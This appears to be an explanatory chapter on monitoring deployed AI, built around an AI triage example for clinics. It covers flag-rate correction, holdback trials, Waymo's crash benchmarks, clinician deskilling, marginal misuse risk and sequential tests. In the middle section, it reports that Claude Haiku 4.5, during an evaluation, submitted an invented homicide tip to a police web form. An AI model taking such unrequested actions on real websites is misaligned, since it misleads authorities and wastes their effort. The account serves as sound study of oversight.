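Suppose the clinics add a second AI that reads each message together with the first AI's decision and flags suspected misses. It flags 90% of the real misses (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 99.9% of the messages that the first AI sorted correctly (its specificity). In 100,000 messages there are 10 misses, and the second AI flags 9 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 messages. The nurses therefore receive about 109 flags, of which 9 are real misses.

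That may still be a very good use of their time. Reading 11 flags a day would let them catch nearly one missed emergency a day. But the flag rate, 109 per 100,000, is about eleven times the true miss rate. If f is the share of messages that the detector flags, p the true share of misses, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the real misses that the detector flags, and the second is the false flags. Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

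p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the clinics' figures, this is 0.00009 divided by 0.899, or 10 per 100,000.

The correction depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. If it were 99.89% instead of the 99.9% the clinics use in the formula, the detector would raise about 119 flags and the clinics would calculate 21 misses per 100,000, which would make the AI look worse than the nurses. To measure specificity that precisely, the clinics would have to check nearly 400,000 correctly sorted messages by hand. Chance could also move the number of flags by 20 in either direction over ten days, and the estimate by about as much.

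It's much better to have nurses read the flagged messages. If they check all 109 and confirm 9 misses, dividing 9 by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 10 misses in total, whatever the specificity. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity, which the clinics can measure only with misses they already know about. Those are probably easier to detect, so the detector may look more sensitive than it is.

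Monitoring everything also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company monitors in several stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power.

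The 20% figure is for monitoring models in development, during training, evaluations and internal use, and OpenAI says the overhead varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing is monitored. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what the clinics would pay. The staged design would suit them too, since an inexpensive filter could read all 10,000 messages a day and send a few hundred to a more capable model.

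### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose the AI marks a message about an asthma attack as urgent, a nurse calls within minutes, and the patient recovers at home. The hospital has no record of an emergency, so anyone judging the AI by hospital records would count its correct decision as a false alarm. This happens more often the faster nurses respond.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, study the problem using an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment in five days or discharges the patient without one. If doctors trust the algorithm, they book follow-ups for most high-risk patients, so the patients without follow-up tend to be healthier. Among those patients,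 high-risk predictions appear less accurate than they are, and low-risk predictions appear more accurate.

One remedy is to decide partly at random who gets the follow-up. If a random one in ten high-risk patients goes without it, analysts can count each of them ten times, so that they also represent the similar patients who did get it. Hospitals may reasonably refuse to withhold care like this. Analysts can instead estimate each patient's chance of getting the follow-up from doctors' past choices, but they then have to assume that they have recorded everything that influenced those choices. The method also fails if doctors always follow the algorithm, because then no high-risk patients go untreated. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely when the algorithm is more accurate.

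One simulation study compared six corrected monitoring procedures with an uncorrected one on simulated patients whose true risk changed suddenly partway through. The twelve scenarios varied the size of the change, which patients it affected, and whether it affected people with or without follow-up. The uncorrected procedure gave the fastest alarm when the change affected everyone, but partly because measured performance had already fallen when doctors began using the algorithm, before the risk changed. In some other scenarios it was among the slowest.

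The most effective corrected approach checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, instead of tracking average performance. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those without, because randomising left fewer patients in that group. These results come from a simulation in which doctors followed the algorithm closely, so the procedures might rank differently in a real hospital.

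For messages marked urgent, a simpler option is for the nurse who calls the patient to record whether it was an emergency at the time of the call, whatever happens afterwards. Nobody calls the patients whose messages are marked low-priority, so the clinics would have to phone a few of them at random to get comparable evidence.

### Changed inputs and worse performance

Since evidence about failures comes late, many organisations watch the inputs instead. Naveed and colleagues note that changes in a model's inputs or predictions often serve as a proxy for its performance when the correct answers are unavailable. It's a weak proxy, and Dolin and colleagues argue for testing changes in the data and loss of performance separately. They distinguish three changes in the data:

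- In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the right answer does not. The clinics might start serving a university, for example, and receive more messages from young adults.
- In label shift, the right answers change in frequency, but the messages that go with each answer look the same as before. A bad winter that brings more emergencies of the familiar kinds is an example.
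- In concept drift, the same input now calls for a different answer. If doctors learned that a new drug could cause a dangerous rash, a message about a mild rash might become urgent overnight.

The clinics may be able to detect covariate shift from the messages alone, but they also need the right answers to detect concept drift, because the messages may look the same as before.

The test for changed data starts from the assumption that the old and new data come from the same distribution, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. The test for performance asks whether

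Q₀ − Q₁ > τ

where Q₀ is the system's performance before deployment, Q₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the organisation will tolerate. Dolin and colleagues also describe a version that compares Q₁ with a fixed minimum. The clinics' limit of 15 misses is of this type.

The two tests can give opposite results on the same messages. Suppose the share of messages in Spanish rises from 10% to 10.5% between one block of 100,000 messages and the next. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand, so the input test raises an alarm over a change that probably doesn't matter. Between the same two blocks, the AI's misses rise from 10 to 15. Chance would produce such a rise about one time in six even if the true rate had stayed at 10, so the performance test doesn't raise an alarm.

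*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners have seen both changes in inputs that do no harm and failures that produce no detectable change in inputs. It gives the example of an online shop whose records show fewer page visits by young people. The cause might be an advertising campaign that has temporarily attracted older shoppers, which needs no action; a competitor's sale, which means retraining the model; or a fault in the shop's own data, which has to be repaired. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to look outside the model to find the cause.

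An average can also hide worse performance for one group. Suppose 10 of the 100 emergencies in a block are in Spanish. The AI used to miss 1 of those and 9 of the other 90. After an update it misses 5 in each group, so the total is still 10, but it now misses half of the Spanish emergencies. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have shifted among groups of patients, even when overall accuracy has not changed. The test requires enough confirmed answers in each group, but the clinics would see only 10 Spanish emergencies every ten days.

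Their framework covers predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, but not language models. Even for predictive models, practice lags far behind the framework. A 2024 review they cite found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### How long it takes, and who finds out

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of those pages had a police tip form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists this among several cases in which the company's models misused real websites, some run by US government agencies.

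The police had flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. But Anthropic did not notify them until 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

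The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of specific rules could easily have missed the tip. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

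Finding a failure quickly helps little unless the right person hears about it. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who can act on a finding, and said it was often unclear what should happen after an anomaly. For its models in development, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams.

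In the clinics, a flagged message may come from a patient who is having a heart attack, so it should go to a nurse who can call the patient before it goes to whoever compiles the figures. The nurse should record the first AI's miss even if the call prevents harm, or the detector's success will make the first AI look better than it is.

The supplier needs to know as well, since the clinics can't repair the model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers often don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy them share what they see. They also cite research showing that privacy law can prevent those companies from sharing logs. The clinics could remove identifying details and rewrite the messages before sending them. At one miss a day, a single group of clinics might take months to notice that the AI handles one symptom badly. A supplier that heard from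 50 such customers could collect 50 examples a day.

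## Keeping the alternative under measurement

A chart of the AI's misses could not show the clinics that nurses with the new checklist had overtaken it, because the margin is the difference between two quantities and the chart plots only one of them. The other also becomes harder to obtain once the AI is in use, because nurses who have stopped sorting messages leave no record of how well they would sort them today. The clinics have to keep collecting that evidence deliberately, and they could do it in five ways:

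| Design | What the clinics would do | Main bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdback | Nurses sort a random 5% of messages and the AI sorts the rest | Nurses who rarely sort may lose practice, or take unusual care | Some patients get the worse option |
| Both on the same cases | Nurses and the AI sort the same messages without seeing each other's answers | Nurses may relax if they know the AI is reading too | Nurses do the work that the AI was meant to save |
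| Staggered introduction | Clinics switch to the AI in a random order, a few at a time | Clinics differ in their patients and staff | Late clinics wait, and the comparison ends when the last one switches |
| Matched outside benchmark | Compare the AI with nurses at similar clinics elsewhere | Patients and record-keeping differ in ways that nobody can fully correct | Getting and adjusting other people's data |
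| Historical figures | Compare the AI with the nurses' miss rate before it arrived | Patients, nurses and their tools have changed since | Almost nothing |

A holdback is a randomly chosen share of cases that the alternative still handles. It usually gives the fairest comparison because both groups contain the same mix of patients in the same week. In the bad winter, a holdback would have shown that the AI still missed half as many emergencies as the nurses did, while comparing the AI with the nurses' historical figure would have shown no improvement.

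Running both systems on the same cases is cheap when the alternative is another model. The clinics, for example, can also send each message to an older version and pay only for the extra computing. This doesn't work when the first decision changes what happens next. A car can't repeat a journey under exactly the same conditions, and a user's second message to a chatbot depends on the first reply.

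Staggered introduction suits equipment that an organisation installs one building at a time. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The study compared 42 randomly selected veterans' health facilities that had received an AI tool with 97 that had not, and found that the tool increased the detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison inside one centre, which installed AI in half of its endoscopy units and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Comparing whole sites usually takes more cases than a holdback, because staff and patients are more alike within a site than across sites.

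### How long a holdback takes

The clinics want to know whether the AI, at 10 misses per 100,000, is really worse than nurses with the checklist, at 8. The number of messages they need is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_s / (1 − h) + p_a / h] / (p_s − p_a)²

Here p_s is the AI's miss rate, p_a is the nurses' miss rate, and h is the share of messages held back. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would find a difference one time in twenty if the AI and the nurses were equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square bracket measures how much chance affects the comparison, and it grows when either group is small. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large takes about four times as many messages to detect.

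With half the messages held back, N is 7.85 × 0.00036 / 0.00002², or about 7.1 million. At 10,000 messages a day, collecting that many takes about 700 days. With 5% held back, N rises to about 33.5 million, which takes just over nine years. Both periods are based on the assumption that the clinics eventually learn of every miss. If hospital records showed only half of the misses in each group, both periods would double.

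If the nurses are better, the small holdback does more harm, despite looking more cautious, because the AI keeps sorting 95% of the messages until the test is over. Compared with giving all the messages to the nurses, the half-and-half test would lead to about 71 extra missed emergencies and the 5% test to about 640.

The clinics can still detect a large change with a 5% holdback. The nurses would handle 182,500 messages a year and miss about 36 emergencies at their old rate, or about 15 with the checklist. Under the clinics' written record, the decision reopens if the nurses miss fewer than 15 emergencies per 100,000 messages. Missing 18 or fewer in a year would be good evidence that they had met that condition, since the chance of a count that low would be less than one in twenty if their true rate were still 15 per 100,000. Nurses using the checklist would have about an 85% chance of missing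 18 or fewer. The clinics could therefore learn within a year that the nurses had improved enough to reopen the decision, and then run a larger comparison to settle it.

That comparison could put both on the same cases. Suppose 5 of the misses per 100,000 are messages that both the AI and the nurses would miss. The AI alone then misses another 5 and the nurses alone another 3. Only the messages on which they differ matter, so the formula becomes

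N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

where b and c are the rates at which only the AI and only the nurses miss an emergency. The result is about 1.6 million messages, or 157 days. Whenever the two disagree, a nurse can call the patient that afternoon and find out who was right, without waiting for hospital records. Patients are also safer during the test, because an emergency goes unnoticed only if both miss it. The price is five months in which nurses sort all 10,000 messages a day and also call many patients who turn out to be fine.

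### Whether it is fair to hold cases back

While nobody knows which option is better, choosing between them at random puts no patient at a known disadvantage. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish trial that worked on this basis. The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date of the examination. The researchers did not need patients' consent, partly because the device was approved and minimally invasive. They considered the trial ethical because routine care already included colonoscopies both with and without AI.

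The argument weakens once one option looks better. At the original rates of 10 and 20 misses per 100,000, a 5% holdback would cause about 18 additional missed emergencies a year. The clinics would accept those misses to guard against a larger harm, the 73 additional misses a year from keeping the AI after the nurses had overtaken it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the nurses are to improve and how long the clinics would otherwise take to notice.

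They can avoid most of the harm by having the AI read each held-back message after the nurse has decided. If the AI marks a message as urgent that the nurse marked as low priority, a second nurse calls the patient. The comparison still uses the first nurse's decision. This is much harder when the held-back patients go without a treatment, as with the follow-up appointments that Feng and colleagues studied, because giving them the treatment afterwards would spoil the comparison.

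A rule for ending the test early also helps if the clinics write it before they see any results. If they checked every week and stopped at the first difference that was significant at the 5% level, chance alone would eventually produce one, so the rule has to set a stricter threshold for each early check. If the early results favour the nurses, it makes sense to enlarge the holdback, because most patients are getting the option that looks worse.

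### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has no holdback and instead compares its crash rate with a matched outside benchmark. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rate was 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

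Waymo bases its crash rates for human drivers on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, so the comparison doesn't cover freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated, which Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting, was also 82% lower.

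Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes, because counting crashes would make its cars look more dangerous than they are. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same record as those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

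These are a company's figures about its own product, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US body, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Setting aside the cars' expensive sensors and company branding, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years, and a 91% lower rate of driving into the back of another vehicle.

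IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues depended on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. They also call their method unsustainable because people cannot keep reading every crash account as the fleet grows.

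*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. It covers every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Its pattern agrees with Waymo's results, which show a larger reduction in crashes at intersections than in crashes overall. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169.

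Other objections concern the choice of alternative. The human average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows their effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive sober. Both can be right, because Streetsblog is in effect asking for an absolute limit, which a comparison with current drivers cannot provide.

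For many passengers, the real alternative is probably another taxi or a ride-hailing driver, whose record might be better or worse than average. Waymo has found no public data on these drivers' crashes and mileage that would allow a comparison. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than newer ones, from model years 2018 to 2021.

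Driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags inflate even in an empty car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Any conclusion drawn from the data is limited to those roads. Waymo has not adjusted for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night, and it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone.

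The headline figure pools every driverless mile since the service began, which is its weakest point for somebody monitoring the cars today. Waymo (2026) had counted more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so roughly 50 million of the 271 million came in the following three months. If the injury crash rate had doubled in those months from its earlier level of 0.67, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo pools the miles because shorter periods give less certain results, but it publishes the underlying data, so an outsider can isolate a recent period by subtracting one release from the next.

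It is less clear whether the benchmark allows for human-driven cars getting safer. In June 2026, Waymo said it compared its cars with human drivers "over the same period". But in its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) lists a benchmark file with "2022benchmark" in its name for miles driven from September 2020 to March 2025, which suggests that it used a single year's human figures for the whole period. Teoh and colleagues used the same years for Waymo's cars and human-driven ones, but their data end in 2024.

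The fixed benchmark hardly affects the conclusion at present. Even if human drivers had halved their injury crash rate since the benchmark year, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. It would become a serious problem if the gap narrowed, because the measured margin would stay the same while the real one disappeared.

### When the people who would take over lose practice

Even a perfectly random holdback measures the nurses as they are now, after an AI has done most of their sorting for months. If they have become worse at sorting, the AI's margin over them grows even though the AI has not improved.

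The Polish trial suggests that this can happen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

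| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that the AI raised detection by about 3 points, but detection with the AI was also about 3 points below the same doctors' unaided rate in the first row. Neither 3-point difference is statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the AI helped or that it left patients worse off. But Budzyń and colleagues argue that the same effect could have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, by making doctors in the control group worse at unaided detection.

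The study has several weaknesses. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres had room for more patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload might have lowered detection, and doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months. They may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season and the mix of patients could also have contributed.

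Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as chance would tend to produce if those first figures had been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe the work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems about right.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, but the difference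 between the first and last periods disappeared after adjusting for the patients and other factors. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

Both results may be correct. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI.

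That possibility affects which alternative the clinics should measure. If the clinics switched the AI off tomorrow, nurses who were out of practice would take over, so the holdback gives the right figure for that decision. For a decision about the next five years, a better figure is how well the nurses could perform once they were back in practice.

A poor system can look justified if the alternative gets worse too. Suppose the AI deteriorates from 10 misses per 100,000 messages to 25, while the nurses, who now sort only 5% of the messages, slip from 20 to 30. The holdback still shows the AI missing 5 fewer emergencies per 100,000 messages than the nurses. Yet across both groups, the clinics miss about 190 more emergencies a year than when the nurses sorted every message. The AI would exceed the separate limit of 15 on its own misses, which is a good reason to have that limit.

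The clinics can also measure the nurses' skill directly. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular periods with the AI off. A holdback can serve both purposes if the clinics rotate it among all the nurses. Testing the nurses each year on a new selection of old messages with known outcomes would help separate a loss of skill from a change in the patients, although people may try harder in a test than in ordinary work.

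### Misuse and what other tools already allow

With misuse, the alternative is whatever the attacker would use instead, such as a search engine, a textbook or another company's model. Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what those tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to write malicious software with AI, and 50 succeed using existing models. After a new model arrives, 53 succeed, 30 of them with its help. Its developer might count 30 cases of misuse, but the marginal risk is 3, because 27 of those people would have succeeded anyway. If a rival then releases an equally useful model, the number of successful attackers stays at 53, but the marginal risk of the first model falls to about zero because withdrawing it would no longer prevent anything.

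Downloadable models are especially important in this calculation, because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. Commitment 6 of the EU's code of practice (Samwald et al.) requires companies to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

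The exemption covers security only, so the company must still take measures against misuse by ordinary users. It can begin to apply without any change to the company's model, once someone else releases a better one. The commitment does not specify which capabilities count. A model that is weaker overall might still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing a toxin, so a company that relied on general test scores could remove protection from a model worth stealing.

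Some companies have gone further and made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly allowed the company to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 allowed a similar reduction, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little risk. The company said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

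The argument for such clauses is that safeguards block some legitimate requests, such as those from a biologist working on a vaccine. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards still block these requests but prevent little harm. They may even increase harm by sending ordinary users to less careful competitors. A company that loses its customers also has less influence over how the industry behaves.

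One objection to letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker is that standards fall step by step. Suppose company A blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and company B releases an equally capable model that blocks 80. A can relax to 85 and still be more protective than B. If B's next model blocks 70, A can go to 75. Each time, A can truthfully argue that attackers gain little they could not already get from B. But after two steps, A lets through 25 of every 100 dangerous requests, up from 1, and the less careful company has in effect set the standard for both.

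OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk would limit the company if it measured the increase from a fixed starting point. If each assessment starts from the current level of risk, a series of small increases can all pass. The company applying the clause also has an interest in finding that its competitor's model is dangerous, so an outside evaluator should confirm that finding. The risk tiers that companies must define under Measure 4.1 of the code are steadier because they depend on the model's own capabilities, so a competitor's release does not by itself move a model to a lower tier.

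A clause could also require A to restore its old level if B repaired its safeguards or withdrew its model, since A would then have no reason for the lower one. B can do either while it runs the model on its own servers. But if B has let people download the model, copies will stay in circulation, and A may never have to restore the old level.

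## Setting tripwires: thresholds, false alarms and delay

Under the clinics' written record, the decision reopens if the AI misses more than 15 emergencies per 100,000 messages, but the record doesn't specify how many messages to count first. The clinics receive 10,000 messages a day, so two misses in one day amount to 20 per 100,000. An AI that averages one miss a day is within the limit, but it will have two or more misses about one day in four. Staff who compared each day's count with the limit would therefore get a false alarm nearly twice a week. But if they waited for a full year's count, an AI that was over the limit could run all year before anyone acted. A usable tripwire therefore needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to trigger it.

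### Five kinds of tripwire

Some events should trigger a tripwire the first time they happen. Suppose the AI isn't allowed to write to patients, but it messages a woman with chest pain and tells her not to worry. The clinics assumed this was practically impossible, so a single case is strong evidence that they have misunderstood the system. A missed heart attack may be just as bad for the patient, but the clinics expected the AI to miss about 365 emergencies a year when they deployed it. A tripwire that fired at the first miss would shut down any triage service within days, including the nurses'.

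For failures that the clinics expect and can count, the natural tripwire is the AI's failure rate. It can enforce an absolute limit, but it can't distinguish a worse AI from a winter with harder cases. A tripwire on the difference between the AI's failure rate and the nurses' can, but it is slower because chance affects both counts, and it works only while someone is still measuring the nurses' failure rate.

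A change that breaks an assumption behind the deployment, such as a new version from the supplier, can trigger a tripwire before anyone is harmed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats evidence about reliability as expiring when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and calls for retesting the affected parts. Most updates do no harm, so retesting is usually a better response than withdrawing the system.

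An expiry date takes effect without evidence of a problem, so it suits a system with a short track record or one whose failures are hard to see.

Checking a tripwire for a forbidden message, a new version number or a date takes no statistics, because the event has either happened or it hasn't. Tripwires based on rates and margins are harder to check, because the clinics see only a sample of what the AI would do.

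### How sure to be before switching

Suppose the clinics suspect that an update has damaged the AI. Let q be the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is now worse than the nurses. If it is worse, keeping it until the next review costs L. If it is still better, dropping it costs G, the benefit that the clinics would give up by mistake. The changeover itself costs C in either case. The clinics should go back to the nurses when

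qL > C + (1 − q)G

The left side is the expected loss from continuing. The right side is the cost of switching plus the expected cost of being wrong. Solving for q gives

q > (C + G) / (L + G)

If the next review is 90 days away, the clinics will receive 900,000 messages before then. The nurses, at their original rate, would miss 180 emergencies, a healthy AI would miss 90, and a damaged one that misses 40 per 100,000 would miss 360. Keeping a damaged AI would therefore add 180 missed emergencies (L), and dropping a healthy one would add 90 (G). If confusion during the changeover adds another 18, the clinics should switch once q, the probability that the AI is damaged, passes 108/270, or 40%. Waiting until they were 95% sure, as a researcher might before publishing, would be a mistake, because keeping a damaged AI does twice as much harm as dropping a healthy one, not counting the changeover.

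Under the same formula, weaker evidence can justify a less disruptive response. Asking nurses to reread part of the low-priority pile takes little work and gives up almost none of the AI's benefit, so C and G are both small and a much lower q is enough.

To get q from a count of misses, the clinics need a starting estimate of the chance that the AI is damaged. They convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed counts are if the AI is damaged than if it is healthy. If the starting estimate is 1 in 50, the ratio must be about 33 before q reaches 40%. Just after an update that they think had a 1 in 5 chance of causing damage, a ratio of 2.7 is enough. People will disagree about the starting estimate, which is one attraction of methods that fix the rate of false alarms instead.

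The threshold for bringing the AI back should be stricter than the one for withdrawing it. Returning means paying C a second time, so the clinics should do it only when (1 − q)G exceeds C + qL, or

q < (G − C) / (L + G)

With the same numbers, that is 72/270, or about 27%. If q is between 27% and 40%, the clinics should keep whichever system they are using. With a single threshold, they would switch back and forth if q hovered around one third, and each switch would lead to 18 missed emergencies.

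Repeated attempts are another reason to be strict. A damaged version with a 10% chance of passing the test for return has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries, so the supplier shouldn't be able to keep resubmitting the AI until it passes by luck.

### Why frequent checks inflate false alarms

An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time somebody runs it. The clinics' rule of investigating any ten-day block with more than 15 misses has about the same chance of a false alarm per block, so over a year an AI that is working normally is more than 80% likely to set off at least one investigation.

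Testing all the data collected so far, rather than only the newest batch, slows the rise in false alarms but doesn't stop it. If a 5% test is repeated on a steadily growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five looks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. Each look is another chance for an unlucky run of data to cross the threshold, and the crossing counts as an alarm even if the next day's data would have reversed it.

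Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ran a standard test on simulated data in which nothing changed. The test was set to allow a 10% false alarm rate. It stayed within that limit when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked continuously. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried what the paper describes as the usual industry method for checking an AI judge against human scores, a significance test repeated on a rolling window of recent data. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

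If the clinics divided their 5% among all the looks they plan to take, they would correct for more independent chances of a false alarm than there are, because successive looks share most of their data. This would make genuine changes harder to detect.

### Adding up the evidence day by day

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), from 1945, is built for data that arrive a little at a time. The clinics first choose two rates to compare, λ₀ = 1 miss a day for a healthy AI and λ₁ = 2 for one whose misses have doubled. If misses occur independently and at a steady rate, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a day with x misses is

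z = x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) = 0.693x − 1

The clinics keep a running total, subtracting 1 for a day without misses and 0.31 for a day with one miss, and adding 0.39 for a day with two and 1.08 for a day with three. They conclude that the rate has doubled if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and that it hasn't if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of overlooking a real doubling. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the two limits are about 2.77 and −1.56.

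The SPRT tests whether the rate has been 2 all along. It is bad at detecting an AI that was healthy for months and then got worse, which a monitor has to do. If the clinics kept adding to the same total, it would fall by about 0.31 a day while the AI was healthy and reach about −31 after 100 days. Once the misses doubled, the total would take about 80 days just to climb back to zero.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart of 1954 avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

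S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t)

Six days on the clinics' chart might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 2.24 | 1.93 |

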